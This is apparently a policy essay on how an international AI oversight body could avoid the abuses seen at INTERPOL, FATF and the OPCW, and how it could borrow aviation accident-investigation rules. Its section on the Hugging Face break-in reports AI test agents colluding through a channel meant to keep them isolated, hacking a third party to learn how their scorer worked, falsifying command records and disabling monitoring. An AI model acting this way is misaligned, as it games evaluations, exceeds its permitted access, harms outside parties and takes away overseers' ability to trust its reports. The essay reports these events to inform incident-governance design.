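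INTERPOL issued a record 15,548 Red Notices in 2024, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of INTERPOL Red Notices issued*. That year the task force refused or cancelled 2,462 Red Notices and wanted-person diffusions, up from 1,598 in 2023. Most were refused or cancelled for reasons unrelated to politics, such as missing information. NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* attributes 194 to Article 3 and 111 to Article 2, together about one in eight.

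The commission received 2,586 new admissible requests in 2024 and closed 2,717. It upheld 60% of the complaints that sought deletion. That rate can't be applied to all notices, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain and some bureaus lost only because they didn't reply. In the harder cases, which the commission decided at its full sessions, it found 65% of the files compliant.

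Many people with good grounds for complaint never make one. Fewer than 10% of the 86,000 Interpol Red Notices in circulation are public, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, and many people learn that they are wanted only when a border officer stops them. At least 322 complainants had their files removed in 2024, but the total number of bad files is probably much higher.

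### Forty-three months in Morocco

Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from Xinjiang in western China, left the country in 2012 after what he described as growing harassment by the authorities. He settled in Turkey, but police in Istanbul began to question him around 2016. In July 2021 he set off via Casablanca for Amsterdam, where he hoped to get asylum. Moroccan police detained him at the airport on a Red Notice that China had requested. Hasan says Beijing was punishing him for his work on behalf of other Uyghurs.

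INTERPOL withdrew the notice in August 2021, apparently after receiving new information. That was fast by its standards, but Morocco was already holding Hasan for extradition and did not need the notice to continue. Morocco's highest court approved the extradition in December. The government never sent him to China, but it kept him in jail for 43 months, until 2025. He now lives in Canada with his family. In an interview for *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026), he asked why INTERPOL had not looked into who he was before it circulated his name.

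INTERPOL corrected its mistake within weeks, but Hasan still lost three and a half years. Even a quick review after publication therefore cannot replace a good review beforehand.

### Did the reforms work?

INTERPOL has tried to improve both. It set up the task force in 2016, and the task force began re-examining older notices in 2018. New rules strengthening the commission took effect in 2017, members approved more money for it in 2024, and its new online portal opened in March 2026. Under a refugee policy adopted in 2017, INTERPOL also generally refuses to process a request against a refugee if the request comes from the country the refugee fled.

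Refusals have risen since then, but that could mean better screening, more abuse, or both. The leaked files are more informative. In September 2024 Russia had 4,817 Red Notices and 5,240 wanted-person diffusions in circulation, more than any other country. Over ten years, about 700 people complained to the commission about Russian requests, and at least 400 succeeded, according to Holod's *Россию обвинили в использовании Интерпола для преследования критиков Кремля* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting on the leak. Turkey, in second place, had a third as many complaints.

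About 90% of Russian requests passed their first screening in 2024. This alone proves little, since Russia has many real criminals to look for. But nearly half of the 194 Russian files that the commission reviewed that year broke the rules. INTERPOL told the BBC that some of the accusations were based on misunderstandings of its systems or contained factual errors, according to JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026).

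One of the Russian targets was Igor Pestrikov, a major shareholder in a company whose magnesium and rare earths go into military equipment. He said the state wanted to nationalise the company and saw him as a threat. Investigators accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds, and he fled to France in 2022. Russia then sent a diffusion to selected countries. The commission took seven months to delete it, concluding that the Russian account was "formulaic" and the case mostly political. Pestrikov could not leave France for nearly two years. His case is a warning for AI researchers, many of whom also work for companies their governments consider strategically important.

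Staffing is part of the problem. The task force has 45 people, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper*. Even if they had all done nothing but check new Red Notices in 2024, each would have had about 345 to check, and they also have to handle diffusions, refused requests and old files.

INTERPOL can penalise countries that repeatedly break its rules by reviewing their requests more closely or suspending their access. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it began checking every Russian notice and diffusion before release, and it later extended the checks to Russian messages. An internal memo from January 2025 still described "flagrant violations". INTERPOL took no such measures against Turkey, although its share of non-compliant files was higher than most countries', according to another memo. Disclose reports that INTERPOL has since lifted the Russian restrictions.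 Charlie Magri, a former INTERPOL lawyer who now represents people named in notices, told Tatlow that the restrictions may have been at least partly lifted, but that even specialists were not sure.

INTERPOL says that keeping penalties confidential encourages the country concerned to cooperate and avoids politicising the process. This may be true of a police force that made honest mistakes, but it is less convincing for a government that abuses the system on purpose, because secrecy spares it embarrassment and prevents courts elsewhere from treating its requests with suspicion.

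Governments have also moved to channels with fewer checks. In one leaked message, Moscow told police in Abu Dhabi that INTERPOL had refused a Red Notice, but still asked for help finding the suspect. Turkish police gave Russia information about Gleb Karakulov, a defector from President Putin's security service, while the restrictions on Russia were in force. Belarus used the stolen-vehicle database. In August 2024, police at the Albanian-Greek border arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, because her car was listed as stolen. INTERPOL later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the database.

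INTERPOL's members then reduced oversight of the messages. Under amendments adopted in 2024 and 2025, neither the Secretariat nor the review commission may read messages sent between bureaus unless someone copies them in, gives permission or alerts them to a possible violation. Police have good reasons to keep investigations confidential, but the target of a message will rarely know it exists, so there will seldom be anyone to report a violation.

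The 2025 changes had mixed effects on complaints as well. In *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules on the Processing of Data*, Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026) welcome a 45-day limit for the Secretariat to tell the commission whether it holds a file, since some replies used to take six months. They are more worried that the commission may now have to wait for the Secretariat to finish its own review, which has no firm deadline. Someone detained while awaiting extradition might therefore not get an urgent order in time.

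In Hong Kong in late 2026, INTERPOL's members made the Silver Notice permanent. It is a request to trace a suspect's assets. Ben Keith, a London lawyer, says it has fewer checks than a Red Notice, is harder to remove, and can lead banks to freeze or close accounts. INTERPOL's reforms have probably made it harder to misuse Red Notices, which get the most attention, but a patient and inventive government still has several other ways to pursue its opponents.

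### When the standard itself is the excuse

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and assesses how well countries apply them. It does not circulate people's names, but it puts countries that perform poorly on a public "grey list", which can make foreign banks wary of doing business in them. Governments therefore have a strong reason to pass laws that will impress its assessors.

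In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, FATF told governments to prevent terrorists from using charities to raise or move money. It described non-profit organisations as "particularly vulnerable" to such abuse. Some governments took this as a reason, or an excuse, to control the whole sector.

In December 2020, after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law that was nominally about the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It also let the interior minister suspend associations' staff and board members who were on trial for terrorism offences. Turkish prosecutors have often brought such charges against human-rights activists. The same year, Serbia's anti-money-laundering office asked banks for the financial records of dozens of journalists and civil-society groups. FATF's standard required neither measure, but both governments could present these actions as international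 good practice.

FATF removed the words "particularly vulnerable" in 2016 and asked governments to identify the organisations that were actually at risk. In 2021 it began to study the unintended consequences of its standards. In 2023 it rewrote the recommendation on non-profits to require that measures be focused, proportionate and based on risk, and not unduly disrupt legitimate work. These changes are sensible, but the first took fifteen years, and FATF cannot repeal the laws that governments passed in the meantime.

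An AI verification body could create the same incentive if it rated states on how strictly they policed research. A government could improve its rating by prosecuting more scientists, and would start with the ones it disliked. The body's assessors should therefore mark states down for excessive as well as weak enforcement.

### A dissident scientist under Article IX

MIRI's proposed agreement bans some AI research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms could let someone build a dangerous system with fewer chips. To enforce the research ban, Article IX of the earlier draft, from If Anyone Builds It, requires each state to create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in nearby fields and imposes penalties severe enough to deter forbidden work. The treaty's international agency could interview researchers, monitor where they work and where they are, and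 place auditors in high-risk organisations, and states would have to assist it.

Suppose a machine-learning scientist in State A criticises her government for using AI to identify protesters. She moves to State B and applies for asylum. Before she left, she published a method for training models more cheaply. State A now claims that she is secretly continuing this work, which the treaty forbids.

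Suppose State A wants to find an opponent who is a researcher, and accuses her of doing banned research. The accusation would be plausible, because her published work is close to the banned kind and it is hard to disprove a claim about unpublished work. State A could report her to the international agency, which would have grounds to interview her and track her whereabouts. The agency would report its findings to the treaty's Executive Council. In the later version of the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Council's first members are the United States and China, and other powerful states may join. If State A or one of its allies had a seat, State A could learn where she lived. Article IX says that the reports should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but it gives her no right to see or contest the accusation.

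State A could also ask INTERPOL for a Red Notice, and the treaty would help it get one. The Repository of Practice discusses a suspect accused of exporting, without a licence, goods with both civilian and military uses. INTERPOL would usually accept such a request, particularly where nuclear weapons are involved, because states have international obligations to stop the trade. By the same reasoning, a treaty that obliged states to punish AI research could make a charge against a researcher look like an ordinary crime. Dual criminality would give the researcher little protection against extradition, for the same reason as with the AI offences proposed for the UN Cybercrime Convention.

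A note to the earlier draft suggests that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. INTERPOL has cooperated on such crimes since 1994, so this classification would further weaken an Article 3 objection. She could still argue that her asylum claim and her criticism of the government make the case predominantly political. If State B recognised her as a refugee, INTERPOL's refugee policy should protect her too, but State B might take a long time to decide.

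Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the current path carries more of that risk. They expect advanced AI to make mass surveillance and police-state oppression easier, and they describe their research restrictions as narrowly targeted. Their comparison is reasonable if they are right about where AI is heading. But they compare their agreement with no agreement, which does not justify tracking individuals if a version with less tracking would work nearly as well.

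There is a serious argument for some tracking of researchers. Once inspectors are watching the large chip clusters, researchers' knowledge becomes one of the main ways around the ban, and few people have it. The earlier draft cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model. A body with so few people to watch could consider each case properly, but it would also hold a short list of the people governments would most like to control.

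### Filters for an AI body

The founding treaty should give the body no power to request arrests, because states that want to arrest a researcher already have courts, extradition treaties and INTERPOL. The treaty should also include a clause stating that the body's findings are not evidence of anyone's guilt and that a charge of forbidden research can still be political. INTERPOL would remain free to interpret its own constitution, but the clause would make it harder for a state seeking an arrest to claim that the treaty settles whether the charge is political.

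The body should name states and facilities in its public findings, but not individuals. It could report that a data centre in State B had carried out an undeclared training run, and leave State B to find out who was responsible. This would not hide the identity of a scientist who ran a small laboratory by herself, but it would give a hostile government less information to use against its opponents. Interview notes and addresses should stay with the inspectors and not go to the Executive Council.

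If the body needs to ask another country about a person, someone independent of the accusing state should examine the case before the body shares the name. The same rule has to cover formal alerts, emails and database entries, since INTERPOL's experience suggests that governments will otherwise use whichever channel nobody checks. The body should record every request, and its reviewers should be able to read all the records without waiting for a complaint.

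An AI body could also set a higher standard of evidence than INTERPOL does, because it would employ engineers who could assess the technical claims. An accusing state should have to supply something specific, such as code, training logs, records of chip purchases or a witness the body can interview itself. A published paper and an official's suspicion should not be enough. Governments could still fabricate logs, but that takes more work than writing a vague summary, and the body's engineers could expose a forgery.

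The body should not give a home government any information about a refugee or a person whose asylum claim is pending. If protection began only once asylum was granted, a government could act before then, as China did when Hasan was on his way to Amsterdam. Some asylum seekers may really be doing forbidden research, so the body should pass credible evidence to the country where the person lives and let that country investigate.

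Repeated abuse should have automatic consequences, so that officials do not have to decide each time whether to offend a powerful member. For example, a state might lose the right to name individuals for two years if reviewers found that it had made three accusations in bad faith. The body should publish the penalty but keep the state's other duties in force, because a government with secret data centres might welcome losing its membership rights if inspections stopped too.

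These filters would delay the body's response to true accusations. A researcher who had found a way to train a dangerous model on very few chips could leave for a non-member country while reviewers were still reading the file. The body could reduce this risk by acting quickly against computers while taking more time over accusations against people. Scher and colleagues would ban clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors could visit a suspected cluster within hours without accusing anyone by name.

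In urgent cases, one reviewer could approve asking a single country whether a named person had access to such a cluster. The country would have to delete the name after a week unless a full panel confirmed the request, and it could not use the request as grounds for detention. This would still miss someone who travelled abroad with an idea but had no access to a cluster. People who share MIRI's view of the danger may consider that gap too large. But the body would also need scientists to answer its questions, and few exiles would talk to inspectors who might reveal their address to the government they had fled.

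## Should incident investigation be kept apart from prosecution?

Engineers who know how an AI incident happened may be reluctant to talk because they could lose their jobs or be prosecuted. Civil aviation addresses this problem by separating accident investigation from prosecution. This separation has worked reasonably well even when a government was the main suspect, although the investigators then left it to others to decide who was responsible. No such rules covered the private researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and state attorneys general soon demanded OpenAI's files on it.

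### The aviation rules

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigating authority must be independent, and its work must be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings about blame. Police can still investigate the same crash, but under the annex the two sides must coordinate over evidence they both need, such as wreckage.

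Annex 13 also protects certain records, including cockpit voice recordings, witnesses' statements to investigators, and the investigators' own analysis and draft reports. A state may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority, often a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. If someone wants a record for a trial, the authority must first find that the trial cannot settle an important fact without it. The authority then considers factors such as why the record was made, whether the people in it consent to its release, and whether it points to gross negligence or criminal intent.

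A British court applied this balancing test after a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in August 2015, killing eleven people. The pilot survived and spoke to accident investigators, and the police asked the High Court for the investigators' material. The judges released film from cameras in the cockpit but not the pilot's statements, because they thought releasing those would make people speak less freely to investigators in future. Prosecutors still charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

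The state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, or delegates it to another state or a regional body. The states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. A state whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights. The main participants can comment on the draft report, and if the lead state rejects a comment, the participant who made it can have it attached to the final report. A government that disagrees can therefore put its objection on record without having to block the report.

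These rules should weaken two of the motives for interfering with investigators. A prosecutor gains less from seizing interview notes that a court will probably exclude, and a government has less to fear legally from a report that assigns no blame. The rules do little to discourage a government that wants to frighten witnesses or find out who talked. A finding about causes can also be very embarrassing even if it doesn't assign fault.

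### Two crashes with a government under suspicion

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, 196 of them Dutch. The wreckage fell in territory that Russian-backed separatists controlled. Ukraine had the right to lead the investigation but delegated it to the Dutch Safety Board, the Netherlands' independent accident investigator. This made the findings easier to believe, since Ukraine was at war with the separatists.

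The Board published its final report in October 2015. It found that a warhead carried by Buk anti-aircraft missiles had exploded just outside the cockpit, and that the launch site lay within an area of about 320 square kilometres. It did not say who had fired. It also concluded that Ukraine had had enough reason to close the airspace beforehand, which suggests that delegating the inquiry did not get Ukraine a favourable report. Russia disputed the technical findings, and the Board published Russia's comments.

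Prosecutors and police from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran a separate criminal investigation. Dutch law generally keeps the Board's reports and witness statements out of criminal trials, so the police needed their own evidence. They had access to the same wreckage, used intercepted phone calls, photographs, witnesses and weapons tests, and traced the launcher to a Russian anti-aircraft brigade. In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, in their absence, of murder and acquitted a third Russian. Russia has not handed over any of the convicted men.

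In July 2015 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution to create an international tribunal for the case. Australia and the Netherlands later took Russia to ICAO's governing council, which ruled in May 2025 that Russia had broken its treaty duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. The European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible in July 2025.

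The Board explained the crash within fifteen months, while the first judgment on individual guilt took more than eight years and the ruling against the Russian state almost eleven. If the Board had needed to name the culprit, it would probably have published much later, and Russia's veto might have given it a reason to stop.

The second case began on 25 December 2024, when something struck Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia. The crew flew the damaged jet across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Azerbaijan belongs to the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body that investigates accidents for several former Soviet states, but President Ilham Aliyev rejected a proposal to give it the investigation. He said that its staff were mostly Russian officials and its leaders were Russian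 citizens.

Kazakhstan led the investigation instead, because the aircraft had crashed there. Azerbaijan and Brazil, where the manufacturer Embraer is based, took part, and Brazilian specialists extracted the data from the flight recorders. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, in February 2025, described many holes in the rear of the aircraft, foreign metal objects in the wreckage and a loss of hydraulic power, but did not identify a weapon or blame anyone. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin told Aliyev that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft.

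Putin's admission makes it likely that the investigators were looking at missile damage, but it came from talks between two presidents. Annex 13 gives the lead to the state where the aircraft crashes, so if this one had come down near Grozny, Russia would have been entitled to lead the inquiry into its own missiles. An AI treaty that copied this rule would often give the lead to the United States, where many of the laboratories and data centres are. The treaty should therefore require a state to hand over the lead if its own agencies or a company it depends on may have caused the incident.

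### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and both investigated the July incident themselves. OpenAI told the police and other authorities about it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

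OpenAI had been testing thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The test's developers estimated that between 30 and 40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a system they all used to download software, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

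The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to beat. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they had run. METR found clear examples of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its sample, and all of the examples were small tests.

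METR depended on OpenAI for almost everything it saw. On 29 July the two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. That period left out the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR also could not assess the company's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes.

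The researchers first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. When they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It could not search the company's systems itself or run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had taken out of use.

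OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it had noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also disclosed that it wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its findings. An accident investigator with a legal right to enter, who would not need an invitation, would not have this concern.

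The restrictions affected what METR could conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that an investigator's access to a system determines which causes they can establish and how well their conclusions would survive a challenge in court. Someone with only the logs can reconstruct what an agent did, but usually needs the model and its training data to find out why. METR had roughly this log-only level of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called for inquiries that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

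Unlike aviation investigators, METR also relied on a model involved in the incident. The transcripts were so long that it gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had misled METR. An AI incident-investigation body would need models from several developers, so that it never had to rely on a model under investigation to analyze the evidence.

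### Why the files were not safe

In August, a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*) and told it to stop this kind of testing until it could show it had the tests under control (Reuters, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). Alabama opened a consumer-protection investigation on 24 August, two days before METR published. In September, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Josh Hawley, a Republican, was leading a Senate investigation. California served an investigative subpoena in October and sued on 16 November.

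California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes to the company's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

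Some of the most striking material in California's complaint came from OpenAI. The company had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the complaint includes that figure. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California has a legitimate interest in these facts, and a rule that kept them from the public would be hard to defend. But a lawyer at another AI company could read the complaint and advise colleagues to look less hard for incidents and write less down.

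The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands every document OpenAI holds about the intrusion, whoever prepared it. The subpoena does not name METR, but it appears to cover OpenAI's copy of a private report METR had given the company. That report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let METR publish only thirty. The state also wants the names of everyone involved in the tests and of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing, which would include any engineer who spoke up to prevent an accident.

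Alabama could also subpoena METR. In the United States, courts and many government investigators can demand relevant documents from people who are not accused of anything, and a promise of confidentiality is not normally grounds for refusing. The law protects certain relationships, such as lawyer and client, but it has no general privilege for private safety investigators. A company could hire the investigator through its lawyers, which might protect the notes, but the lawyers would then have a say in what the public learned.

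Even if its claims of privilege succeed, OpenAI must give Alabama the date, the subject and the names of the author and recipients for each document it withholds. A state that mainly wanted to know who had talked to investigators could learn a good deal from those details.

American air-accident investigators have more protection, because federal law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages and restricts access to cockpit recordings. The inviolability of an international AI body's archives would not cover copies held by the company under investigation, so the founding treaty should also protect interview records and draft findings on that company's servers.

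Not everything investigators see should be protected. A cockpit recording captures people talking at work, and pilots might speak less freely if they expected a court to hear it. An AI agent's transcript raises no such concern, except where it contains a user's private data. It is more like an aircraft's recorded speed and altitude, so prosecutors should be able to get the original from the company through ordinary legal procedures. Companies will want to protect trade secrets in these transcripts, and courts already have procedures for that.

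### Bringing the aviation rules to AI

In December 2025 the Future Society gathered 36 experts to discuss how to handle serious incidents. According to its report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the experts think companies stay quiet because disclosure damages their reputation and exposes them to lawsuits and regulators. Punishment makes this worse, but purely voluntary reporting systems miss serious harm. The report recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents, voluntary ones for near misses, and intermediaries that remove identifying details before sharing lessons.

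Two bills in the US Congress would create national investigation boards. One, introduced by Senator Edward Markey in September 2026, proposes a five-member board that could issue subpoenas but not regulations. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would publish its findings and run an anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports the criticism behind the bill, that AI companies mostly investigate their own incidents despite an obvious conflict of interest.

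On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board within CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation. Accounts of the bill's liability clause differ. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* says that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings. Under the first version, a prosecutor could still build a case on what witnesses had told the board. The second would come closer to Annex 13's protection, although it might still let investigators share the underlying interviews.

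Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would instead give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, which could share the reports with intelligence agencies and the police, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. This makes sense for a stolen model, when the police need to act fast, but it would be a poor way to collect engineers' accounts of their own mistakes. A government could have both systems, as long as it gave the police only the short factual alert and not the later interviews.

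All these schemes need a rule for which incidents count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses. It also describes which incidents existing laws cover. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" within two to 15 days, but defines them mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

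The Hugging Face break-in fits these definitions badly. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents did falsify records, but they did so during a test of their hacking skills, and METR found that the purpose was to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the test was "designed to elicit" deception, and an investigation should not have to wait for them to finish.

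*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is and whether containing it requires several countries. An incident would be escalated at once if a developer lost control of a model, someone stole its weights or a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, even if nobody had yet been harmed. Smaller incidents with a common cause would be counted together. A near miss could also lead to an alert. The paper connects this idea to Annex 13, under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame.

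The people who designed the criteria tried them on ten incidents. Five qualified for a full international response, two for an alert and three for neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, so a frightening incident can still fall short of the criteria. The test is modest, since it covered only ten cases and the designers chose them. But the criterion for loss of control would have covered the Hugging Face break-in from the start, if OpenAI had noticed and reported it.

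### Would firms and states escape blame?

Critics of blame-free investigation worry that a company could confess everything to investigators and then tell prosecutors that the evidence was protected. The investigation would produce recommendations for the public but nothing for the victims. This fear is reasonable for a company with OpenAI's resources, especially if governments treated the safety inquiry as a substitute for legal action.

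A parallel criminal inquiry gathers its own evidence. The MH17 prosecutors did not need the Dutch Safety Board's interviews, and the Shoreham case went to trial without the pilot's statements to investigators. Protecting what an engineer tells safety investigators does not protect her emails, the server logs or the conduct they record. Prosecutors can also interview her themselves, with the usual rights for suspects.

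Keeping incident investigation apart from prosecution would be easier with AI in one respect, because both teams can have a copy of the same log, whereas they couldn't both cut up the same piece of wreckage. But the company usually holds the only original, and some of the evidence disappears quickly. Parts of METR's transcripts were missing, often because a reset of an agent's computing environment had wiped its recent activity. The investigators should therefore be able to order an immediate copy of the logs, the model and its settings, and seal a second copy for any later criminal case. A prosecutor would need a court order to open the sealed copy.

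An AI body that both verifies treaty compliance and investigates incidents also needs to separate the two internally. Checking whether a state has broken a treaty is much closer to assigning blame than finding out why a test went wrong is. The Future Society's experts noted that national AI safety institutes get voluntary access to models partly because they do not enforce rules. An engineer would have good reason to say little to an investigator who would later inspect her company for violations. The body's investigators should therefore have separate staff and files from its inspectors, who should have to collect their own proof of a breach.

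Separating investigation from prosecution does little when a state caused the incident on purpose. Blame-free rules help people who would talk if it were safe, but they don't remove the other risks facing a soldier or intelligence officer under orders to keep quiet. Annex 13 requires investigators who suspect deliberate interference with an aircraft to inform the security authorities, which works against a hijacker but is of little use if those authorities were responsible.

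An AI investigation could run into the same difficulty if a government secretly told its agents to attack a foreign hospital and then described the attack as a failed test. The investigators should still establish the technical facts, as the Dutch Safety Board did with the missile and the launch area. They could report which model carried out the attack, what instructions it had received and from which account. A court or another international forum would then decide whether a government was behind that account, using evidence from police and intelligence services. The treaty should name that forum in advance, because after an attack the responsible state would have a strong incentive to block the choice, as Russia did over MH17.

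## Who should appoint, pay and renew the body?

Russia could block a tribunal for MH17 because creating one required the Security Council's agreement. An existing institution has a similar weakness if it needs its members' agreement to continue. They can replace its head, stop paying their share of the budget, or let its mandate run out. Immunity does not protect against any of these actions, because none of them involves arresting or suing an official.

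### Appointment and removal

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, its member states gave him a second four-year term by acclamation. In early 2002 the United States tried to get Brazil to arrange his departure and also asked him to resign, accusing him of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reported that the United States also objected to his offering inspectors to the UN agencies dealing with Iraq's weapons, and claimed that he had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had complained to him about finances and verification. If he did make those threats, the members had good reason to worry, since an inspectorate's head should not use inspections to settle a quarrel. Bustani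 rejected the accusations. He later said that Washington wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical-weapons treaty, which would have made it harder to argue for a war.

The United States first proposed a no-confidence motion against Bustani in the OPCW's Executive Council. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, 17 members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all the council's members. Under that rule, an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The United States then called a special session of the full conference of member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The conference counted only the votes for and against, so 48 votes were enough, although they came from fewer than half of the 98 delegations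 taking part.

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges replied that ending an official's contract early is an administrative decision, even when the motives are political and the organisation's highest body takes it. In July 2003 they set the dismissal aside. They held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that members would destroy this protection if they could end the term whenever they liked. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only if the person could first present a defence to an independent and impartial body.

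The tribunal awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him on his departure, and 50,000 euros for moral injury, where he had asked for a million. He had not asked for reinstatement, and his successor, Rogelio Pfirter, had already held the post for about a year. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* presents the ruling as important for the autonomy of international organisations, and it gives the next dismissed director a strong precedent. But it is a weak deterrent, because removing Bustani cost only about three years' salary, and the OPCW paid it rather than the government that had organised the vote.

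Rules that apply before a dismissal could better protect the head of an AI body. The chemical-weapons treaty did not say how members could remove a director-general, so each side in the dispute over Bustani's removal could claim the law was in its favour. The founding treaty of an AI body should allow removal only for serious misconduct or incapacity, after an independent panel has established the facts. It should also require votes in favour from two-thirds of all members, not just two-thirds of those present and voting. The motion against Bustani would have failed under that rule. Some justified motions would also fail, because many governments prefer to abstain when a colleague is in trouble, but a panel's finding of misconduct would make abstaining harder to defend.

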